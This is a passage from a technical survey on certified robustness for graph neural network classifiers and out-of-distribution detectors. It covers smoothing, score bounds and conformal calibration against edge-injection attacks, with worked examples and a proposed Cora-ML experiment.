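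For handling fake accounts, this version is better than a certificate that counts edges. A fake account with 1,000 connections exceeds any realistic edge budget but uses only one unit of a node budget. For node classification, the guarantee requires the target node's own features to stay the same, because they appear in every subgraph.

The amount of computation is also predictable, because AGNNCert needs $T$ classifications. The example needs 30, whereas Bojchevski and colleagues used a million noisy copies. The developer also has to train the GNN to handle subgraphs with few edges.

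The main weakness is that dividing the graph leaves little information in each subgraph. A node with four edges has neighbours in at most four of the 30 subgraphs. In the other 26 or more, the GNN receives only the node's own features, so it gives the same answer each time. That answer wins by at least 26 votes to 4, which certifies it against ten edge changes even if it is wrong.

For such nodes, the certified accuracy is the accuracy of a model that ignores the graph. Using fewer subgraphs would let the GNN use more of the edges but would reduce the largest possible budget. The method is therefore more informative for nodes with many neighbours, because each subgraph can still contain several of them.

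AGNNCert assumes that the attacker acts after training. A related method, PGNNCert, extends the approach to poisoned training graphs.

### AuditVotes: repairing the graph and filtering the votes

Lai, Zhu and colleagues proposed AuditVotes in 2025 to make smoothing more accurate at large budgets. Strong guarantees need so much noise that the GNN often misclassifies the noisy graphs. For example, if the noise only deletes edges, it must delete about 97% of all edges to certify against 20 added ones, since $0.966^{20}\approx0.5$. AuditVotes adds one step before the GNN and another after it.

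The first step, augmentation, cleans each noisy graph before the GNN classifies it. Augmentation may remove edges that look false and restore ones that are probably missing. The certificate still holds because augmentation becomes part of the classifier.

The second step, conditional smoothing, discards votes that fail a quality test, such as a minimum confidence. This needs a slightly different proof, because an attacker might also change which votes pass. It is enough to show that the winner's lowest possible share of all the copies is larger than the runner-up's highest possible share.

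In the earlier case, each entry flips with probability 0.1 and the attacker changes one entry. Suppose 93% of the copies vote for the winner and 7% for the runner-up. After the attack, the winner's share can fall to $0.1+9\times0.03=0.37$ and the runner-up's can rise to 0.63, so there is no certificate. If a confidence filter cuts the runner-up's share to 0.5% of the copies, an attack can multiply that share by at most nine, to 4.5%. The winner still has at least 37%, so the attack cannot change the label.

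The filter helps only if it removes more wrong votes than correct ones. If a GNN is confidently wrong on noisy graphs, filtering could strengthen the wrong label and even produce a certificate for it.

Lai and colleagues report that on Cora-ML, AuditVotes improved clean accuracy by 437.1% over ordinary smoothing, and certified accuracy (the share of nodes with both a correct label and a certificate) by 409.3% when the attacker could insert 20 edges. These improvements are relative, and accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so ordinary smoothing must have classified fewer than 19% of the nodes correctly. Random guessing among the seven classes would get about 14%. The result shows that cleaning and filtering can greatly improve a smoothed classifier when heavy noise has reduced its accuracy to near chance, but a model that uses only node features would be a more demanding comparison.

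The extra steps add little computation to smoothing if the cleaning is fast, but AuditVotes still has to classify many noisy graphs, and its guarantee still has a small probability of error from sampling. AGNNCert avoids both drawbacks, but AuditVotes lets the GNN use a reconstruction of the whole graph for every vote.

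## Carrying guarantees over to graph detectors

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published certificate for a graph OOD detector, but most of the mathematics needed for one already exists. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* certifies image detectors, and Bojchevski and colleagues certify graph classifiers. Existing theorems can be extended to graph detectors in three ways.

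| Route | What researchers have proved | What a detector still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth the decision | A vote over randomly edited graphs keeps its winner within a budget | "Flag" and "accept" as the two classes, and a new threshold |
| Bound the score | Limits on a GNN's outputs when features change and, for some models, when edges change | A limit on the energy after the detector has averaged it over neighbours |
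| Calibrate the threshold | Conformal prediction can keep its guarantee under attack | "ID" as the only label, and protection for the calibration data |

No paper seems to carry out the steps in the last column, so the bounds in the worked examples are derived from published theorems but are not themselves published results.

### Smoothing the decision

A detector is a classifier with two classes, "flag" and "accept". Bojchevski and colleagues' theorem holds for any function of a graph, so that function can be the whole detector, including message passing, the energy, neighbour averaging and the comparison with $\tau$. The smoothed detector runs the original detector on many noisy copies of the graph and takes the majority decision. The certificate covers edits anywhere in the graph.

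Having only two classes also helps because the theorem's condition is then tight, meaning that no stronger guarantee follows from vote shares alone. With more classes, the condition can fail to certify a prediction that is safe.

Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.8 and adds none, and the detector flags an OOD node in 99% of the noisy copies. By the earlier bound for added edges, if an attacker adds any three edges, at least $0.99\times0.8^3=50.7\%$ of the votes still flag the node, so the attack cannot hide it.

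The old threshold no longer fits, because deleting edges changes the scores of ID nodes too. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, prove how to reset such a threshold for conformal classifiers. For a detector with 199 held-out ID nodes, the procedure becomes:

1. Score every held-out node on many noisy copies of the graph.
2. Take the median score of each node.
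3. Set $\tau$ to the 190th smallest of the 199 medians.
4. Flag a new node if more than half of its noisy scores exceed $\tau$.

If the new node is exchangeable with the held-out ones and nobody has attacked the graph, the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. This holds for any number of noisy copies, as long as every node gets the same number. For the certificate, however, the developer has to estimate vote shares from a sample and allow for the error.

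Noise can also delete all of a node's edges. At a deletion probability of 0.8, a node with four edges loses all of them in 41% of the copies. GNNSafe's averaging formula divides by the number of neighbours, so it is undefined for a node with none. If the code treats the missing average as zero, an isolated ID node with an energy of $-8$ and $\alpha=0.5$ gets a score of $-4$. This is above a threshold of $-4.9$, so the detector wrongly flags the node as OOD. Using the node's own energy as its score avoids this.

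### Choosing how many votes raise an alarm

A classifier normally follows the majority vote, but a detector could flag a node when only a quarter of the copies vote to flag it. The next table assumes the same noise as before. It also assumes that 99% of the votes on the clean graph are correct ("flag" for an OOD node, "accept" for an ID node).

| Share of votes needed to flag | Added edges that cannot cause a miss | Added edges that cannot cause a false alarm |
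|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 25% | 6 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 0 |

An operator who mainly fears hidden fraud could choose 10%, but the drawback is larger than the last column shows. If a tenth of the votes is enough to flag a node, the developer has to raise $\tau$ to keep the clean false-alarm rate at 5%, and fewer OOD nodes will then get 99% of the votes.

The votes are also useful to an operator whose graph may already contain false edges, because a certificate against deletions also covers the graph with those edges removed. With majority voting and the same noise, a node accepted with 90% of the votes stays accepted after any seven edges are deleted. So if an attacker added up to seven edges, the smoothed detector would also have accepted the node on the clean graph. The operator could accept such nodes and send those with weaker majorities for review.

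However, an attacker can make certificates harder to obtain. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used their search attack, EvA, to reduce the number of nodes certified for a smoothed classifier on CoraML. When the attack could change 5% of the edges, the share of nodes with a correct and certified label fell below the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. The classifier's ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so checking it on labelled nodes would not have revealed the attack. Against a detector, the same approach could fill the review queue with harmless nodes.

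### What smoothing may cost on clean data

Nobody seems to have measured how much edge noise harms a graph OOD detector, so the best available evidence comes from classifiers. Lai and colleagues, who developed AuditVotes, report that adding each missing edge with probability 0.1 reduces a smoothed classifier's accuracy to below 50%. On Citeseer, with enough noise to certify against 20 added edges, accuracy was only 14.7%. Cleaning each noisy graph before classification raised accuracy to 70.9%.

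The cleaning step uses node features to predict which edges are real, which could hide some OOD nodes from a detector. If a node is OOD because its links are unusual for its features, a cleaner that removes unlikely edges and restores likely ones would make it look normal. The certificate would remain valid, but the cleaned graph would no longer contain the evidence that the node is OOD. Cleaning is safer when the OOD nodes belong to new classes and have unfamiliar features.

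Lai and colleagues' other step, discarding poor votes, carries over more easily. Their proof allows any filter that depends only on the noisy graph. A detector could therefore ignore the copies in which the target has lost all its edges, though fewer votes would remain to support the certificate.

*AGNNCert* offers a version without random noise, and its fixed groups of edges work just as well when a detector makes the decision on each subgraph. In the version that limits the influence of injected nodes, the detector must average energies along the same one-way paths that the GNN uses to pass messages. Otherwise an injected node could still affect other subgraphs through its energy.

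### Bounding the score: the five-edge example

The second route analyses the score directly. In the earlier GNNSafe example, the OOD node had an energy of $-2$ and four neighbours at $-3$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\tau=-4.9$, adding five edges to nodes with energies of $-12$ was enough to make the detector miss it.

Assume now that no energy can fall below a floor $L$ and that the edits leave all initial energies unchanged. If the node has energy $e$ and $d$ neighbours with average energy $a$, its score after $m$ added edges is at least

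$$\alpha e+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{d\,a+m\,L}{d+m}$$

With $L=-12$ and $m=4$, this is $-1+0.5\times(-7.5)=-4.75$, which is above the threshold, so four added edges are certified harmless. In this example the certificate also covers any mix of four additions and deletions. Deleting two neighbours and adding two, for instance, gives the same average of $-7.5$.

The floor determines how much the certificate covers.

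| Lowest possible energy | Added edges certified |
|---|---|
| −27 | 0 |
| −12 | 4 |
| −9 | 15 |
| −7.8 | Any number |

The easiest way to set a floor on the energies is to clip them, replacing anything below $-12$ with $-12$. Another is to cap the length of the logit vectors. With seven classes, a cap of 10.05 keeps the energy above $-12$. The training penalties in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* only discourage extreme energies, so they do not guarantee a floor.

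A high floor can cause false alarms, because some ID nodes with noisy features are accepted only because their neighbours have low energies. An ID node with an energy of $-1.5$ and neighbours at $-12$ scores $-6.75$, and the detector accepts it. With a floor of $-7.8$, it scores $-4.65$ and the detector wrongly flags it. If their energies are the same, the detector cannot distinguish an OOD node that an attacker has linked to familiar nodes from an ID node that has always had such neighbours.

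A ceiling on energy gives the matching certificate against false alarms. For the earlier ID node, with an energy of $-7$ and four neighbours at $-6$, a ceiling of $-1$ means that seven added edges cannot trigger an alarm, but eight can.

### Why the logits need a bound too

The four-edge certificate relies on the target's own energy staying at $-2$. In an ordinary GNN it doesn't, because every new edge changes the features that the network combines. If the edits drive the target's energy down to $-12$, its score can reach

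$$0.5\times(-12)+0.5\times(-3)=-7.5$$

even when its neighbours have not changed at all. The detector then accepts the node and the certificate is gone.

The table shows how far the target's own energy can drop before the certificate fails, if its original neighbours stay at $-3$ and the floor is $-12$.

| Added edges | Own energy must stay above |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.0 |
| 2 | −3.8 |
| 3 | −2.9 |
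| 4 | −2.3 |

With four added edges, a drop of 0.3 is enough to break it. A useful certificate therefore has to bound the logits and the averaging together, for the target and every node whose energy reaches it.

The simplest solution is to compute the initial energies from node features alone. Edges then affect only the averaging, and the formula above is a complete certificate against edge changes for one round of averaging. If the attacker can link only existing nodes, the floor isn't needed. The worst $m$ additions are links to the $m$ nodes with the lowest energies, so a developer can find the exact worst case by sorting.

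Graph Posterior Network already has this design, since its initial counts depend only on each node's features. Bojchevski and colleagues mention an earlier certificate for PPNP, a classifier that spreads its predictions through the graph with the same kind of PageRank weights. A similar bound should work for Graph Posterior Network's total evidence, though the PPNP certificate requires a limit on the changes at each node. With only a limit for the whole graph, computing the certificate exactly is NP-hard.

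A detector built on an ordinary GNN needs bounds for every layer. The energy can only fall when a logit rises, so an upper limit $u_k$ on each logit gives

$$S^{(0)}(v)\ge-\log\sum_k e^{u_k}$$

If a three-class model's logits for the target cannot exceed 2, 1 and 0 within the budget, the target's energy stays above $-2.41$. According to the table, that is enough for a budget of three added edges but not four, provided the original neighbours' energies do not fall.

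The methods of Zügner and Günnemann and of Chen, Marussy and colleagues provide such limits for feature changes. The second method is also differentiable, so a developer could train the network to keep its bounds tight. For edge changes, Roblight, the exact verification tool described earlier, computes bounds with some edges marked as unknown. GNNSafe's averaging works like a GNN layer without learned weights, so a tool like Roblight could treat the energy as another node feature and each round of averaging as another layer, using the same set of unknown edges throughout. Bounding the logits and the averaging separately is also valid, but it lets the attacker use different edges in each calculation, which loosens the bound.

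### Bounding an average over noisy graphs

Smoothing can also bound the score without any analysis of the network. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, extend the sparsity-aware certificate from votes to average scores. They suggest using it for GNNs that predict numbers, and an OOD score is a number. Their bound requires the score to have a known minimum and maximum, as clipped energies do.

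With noise that only deletes edges, the bound is short enough to derive by hand. All $m$ added edges disappear with probability $p_-^m$, and otherwise the score is at least $L$. If the average noisy score on the clean graph is $\bar S$, the average after the attack is at least

$$p_-^m\,\bar S+(1-p_-^m)\,L$$

If $p_-=0.8$, $\bar S=-2.5$ and $L=-12$, one added edge can bring the average no lower than $-4.4$, which is above $-4.9$, but two could lower it to $-5.9$. Raising the floor to $-9$ would certify two edges. That is fewer than the four edges in the earlier example, but this bound accounts for every effect of an edge, including changes to the target's own energy. As with voting, the developer would have to reset $\tau$ on noisy ID scores.

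### Conformal control of false alarms

The third route gives a guarantee for the whole ID population. *Conformal Graph-level Out-of-distribution Detection* introduces CGOD, a method for whole graphs such as molecules. Cai and colleagues explain how it works. CGOD starts from a pretrained detector and scores several altered versions of each graph's representation, then combines these scores. One set of ID graphs serves to learn the alterations, and a separate set of $n$ ID graphs provides calibration scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$. A new graph $G$ gets the conformal p-value

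$$p(G)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ S_i\ge S(G)\}}{n+1}$$

CGOD flags the graph if this value is below a chosen level $\alpha_0$. With 199 calibration graphs, a new graph that scores higher than all but four of them has a p-value of $5/200=0.025$, so a 5% test flags it. With only nine calibration graphs, the smallest possible value is 0.1, so a 5% test cannot flag any graph.

The guarantee requires exchangeability. If the new graph is ID and could equally well have been any of the 200, its score is equally likely to take any rank, and the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha_0$. This holds however good or bad the score is, provided the developer does not use the calibration or test graphs to design it. Cai and colleagues warn that, for this reason, detectors that update themselves on test graphs need a new argument.

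*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains two limits of the guarantee. First, it is marginal, meaning that it averages over possible calibration sets. With 199 calibration scores and a 5% level, the false-alarm rate for one set will usually be between 2% and 8%. Second, all the new inputs share one calibration set, so their p-values are dependent. Bates and colleagues prove that, despite this dependence, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the expected share of false alarms among all flagged inputs. *Conformal novelty detection for multiple metabolic networks* applies conformal methods to graphs in biology, also to control false discoveries.

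None of these guarantees covers attacks. They assume that a test graph's score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, which is no longer true if an attacker alters an ID graph until its score exceeds all of them. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) attacks the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which tests many inputs at once. In simulations with 1,000 test points and a standard outlier detector, changing a limited number of conformal p-values disrupted the procedure's control of false discoveries.

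### Keeping the false-alarm limit under attack

Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee when test inputs are altered. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels. An OOD detector is the special case in which the only label is "ID", and it flags an input when the set is empty. The published theorems therefore apply directly to OOD detectors.

In Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski's argument, an unaltered ID input $x$ has a score $S(x)$ of at most $\tau$ with 95% probability. If an attacker changes $x$ to $\tilde x$, the detector computes a certified lower bound on the scores of all inputs that could have been changed to $\tilde x$ within the attack budget. This bound cannot exceed $S(x)$, because $x$ is one of those inputs. The detector flags $\tilde x$ only when the bound exceeds $\tau$, so its false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% under any attack within the budget.

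The developer can also bound the calibration scores, using the highest score that each calibration input could reach under attack to set $\tau$. New inputs then need no bounds of their own, which saves a lot of computation. For an existing detector, the share of calibration inputs whose highest score under attack exceeds the current threshold estimates the worst-case false-alarm rate. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) provides a rigorous version of this check for ordinary conformal prediction that holds for all budgets at once.

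Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's 2025 method, BinCP, needs only one certificate for the entire calibration set. A detector using it would accept an input if at least 90% of its noisy copies score at or below $\tau$. If the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.8, three added edges can reduce a 90% share to $0.9\times0.8^3=46\%$. Lowering the requirement to 46% guarantees that every ID node the detector would have accepted before the attack is still accepted after it.

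Computing time has also fallen. Earlier methods needed about 10,000 noisy copies per input, and BinCP used as few as 150 on CIFAR-10. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one. Its guarantee includes the randomness of that copy, so it limits the overall error rate but does not certify the decision on any one input.

The graph experiments are much narrower than the theory. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski tested classification, not OOD detection, using a GCN on Cora-ML. The attacker could add at most one node feature and delete at most three, but couldn't change the edges. The test nodes were also part of the training graph, so the model could have memorised the clean data. The sizes of the prediction sets can still be compared fairly, and BinCP's were smaller than those of the 2024 method. But they acknowledge that a realistic threat model for graphs remains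 unaddressed.

This route limits false alarms but not misses. A detector that flags 5% of its inputs at random satisfies the conformal guarantee, yet it misses 95% of the outliers. Making the guarantee robust also makes it easier for an attacker to get an outlier accepted. In the example above, the 90% rule flags an OOD node with half of its noisy scores below $\tau$, but the 46% rule accepts that node even without an attack.

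Using conformal calibration to limit misses instead of false alarms would require a calibration set of OOD inputs. A bank with 199 confirmed cases of a new kind of fraud could choose a threshold that catches 95% of similar cases. That guarantee would not cover the next new kind of fraud, which an OOD detector is meant to catch. An operator worried about misses needs one of the first two routes, and could add conformal calibration to limit false alarms.

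### When the attack reaches the calibration data

Calibration is easy to protect for molecules because one molecule's score does not depend on any other, so an attacker who alters a test molecule does not affect the calibration set. In a social or payment network, an edge added to hide the target can also change the scores of calibration nodes, and therefore the threshold.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski tested a related attack on CIFAR-10, in which the attacker flipped labels in the calibration set. One flipped label reduced the share of prediction sets containing the true label from 89.7% to 87.2%, and two reduced it to 85.9%. Their robust version kept this share at about 90%, and the average set grew only from 1.41 to 1.62 labels. They also proved a guarantee against attackers who alter the inputs of up to $k$ calibration points.

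The damage such an attacker can do to a detector depends on how many calibration scores they can alter. Let $\tau$ be the 190th smallest of 199 calibration scores. Raising five scores can move $\tau$ at most to the original 195th smallest. Raising ten can move it arbitrarily high, so that the detector accepts everything. An operator who expects at most five altered scores can use the 185th smallest instead, which cannot exceed the original 190th. On clean data, this increases the permitted false-alarm rate from 5% to 7.5%. Guarding against false alarms requires a higher threshold, so one threshold cannot fully guard against both missed detections and false alarms.

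An attack can alter far more scores than edges. If an attacker links a target to a hub with 200 neighbours, including 20 calibration nodes, that single edge may change all 20 scores. So $k$ has to include every calibration node whose score the attack could change.

An operator could instead compute the calibration scores once, on a trusted copy of the graph, and keep them. But real graphs grow, and their nodes tend to gain edges, so the scores of new nodes on the larger graph are no longer exchangeable with the old scores from the smaller one. Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe the usual remedy of recalibrating on the current graph. That restores the guarantee on clean data but gives the attacker access to the calibration scores again. One compromise would be to recalibrate on the current graph after removing every edge the operator does not yet trust, and to treat new nodes the same way.

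### A certificate cannot improve a weak detector

A certificate against misses protects only OOD nodes that the detector already catches. In Cai and colleagues' benchmark, with a threshold that accepted 95% of ID nodes, Graph Posterior Network also accepted 91.6% of the nodes from new classes on graphs whose edges did not depend on class. Even a perfect proof method could therefore certify at most 8.4% of the new-class nodes.

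The detectors did no better than guessing on changes in features or structure, so there was even less detection performance to certify. High classification accuracy did not help either. On graphs where nodes linked mostly to their own class, one classifier labelled 98.4% of ID nodes correctly, but GNNSafe's AUROC for detecting new classes with that classifier was only 58.6%.

Better training cannot remove this problem in every case. Fang and colleagues proved in 2024 that OOD detection is not learnable in general without assumptions about the OOD data. A developer who trains on ID data cannot control which outliers arrive later, and some may have the same features and connections as ID nodes. Any detector flags both at the same rate, so one with a 5% false-alarm rate misses 95% of those outliers. To avoid this, practical detectors rely on the assumption that outliers differ from ID data in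 some visible way. Cai and colleagues list learnability on graphs as future work, including which differences survive after a GNN has combined each node with its neighbours.

Certificates that a detector will not miss an OOD node also assume that the node remains OOD after the edits. If a node was OOD because of its unusual links and the edits have made it typical, a certificate that the detector still flags it would guarantee a false alarm. Edge certificates therefore make most sense for nodes that are OOD because of their content, such as a paper on a new subject.

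### An experiment to run

A small team could test the first two routes on Cora-ML. They would hold out some subjects as OOD classes, because adding a citation does not change a paper's subject. On the similar Cora network, NODESAFE detected most of the nodes from held-out classes, so there are many detections to protect. The team would remove the test nodes from the training graph, keep 199 ID nodes for calibration and repeat everything on five random splits.

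Three detectors would make a useful comparison:

1. A density score fitted to the raw node features. Edge changes cannot affect it, so all its detections hold under any edge budget.
2. A network that computes energies from features alone, clips them and averages them once over neighbours. Sorting the energies gives its exact worst case.
3. NODESAFE with a GCN, smoothed by deleting edges with probability 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9. The developer trains the GCN on noisy graphs too, as Bojchevski and colleagues do.

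The attacker adds 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 edges at each OOD node, and a second run limits the additions to half the node's original number of edges. The team first sets all thresholds on a trusted copy of the graph, with a 5% false-alarm rate, then repeats the test with thresholds computed on the attacked graph to measure how much the attack gains through the calibration nodes.

Smoothing is practical at this size because each noisy copy of the graph provides a vote for every node. If 99% of 10,000 copies flag a node, the true probability that a noisy copy flags it is at least about 98.5%, with a total error probability of 1% across a thousand nodes. At a deletion probability of 0.8, that is just enough to certify the flag against three added edges.

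The main result should be the certified detection rate, which is the share of all OOD nodes that the detector flags and the proof covers. The team should also report the share that the detector still flags after the strongest attack found by the two-stage search proposed earlier for testing graph detectors. The true worst-case detection rate lies between the two. Both should be reported separately for nodes with few and many neighbours, along with the miss rate without an attack and the false-alarm rate among ID nodes whose edges the attack has changed.

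The density score, which doesn't use the graph, is the baseline for the other two detectors. If it detects 40% of the OOD nodes, a smoothed GNN with a certified detection rate of 30% at three false edges offers a weaker guarantee. If the GNN's certified rate is 50%, using the graph improves detection even with three false edges.
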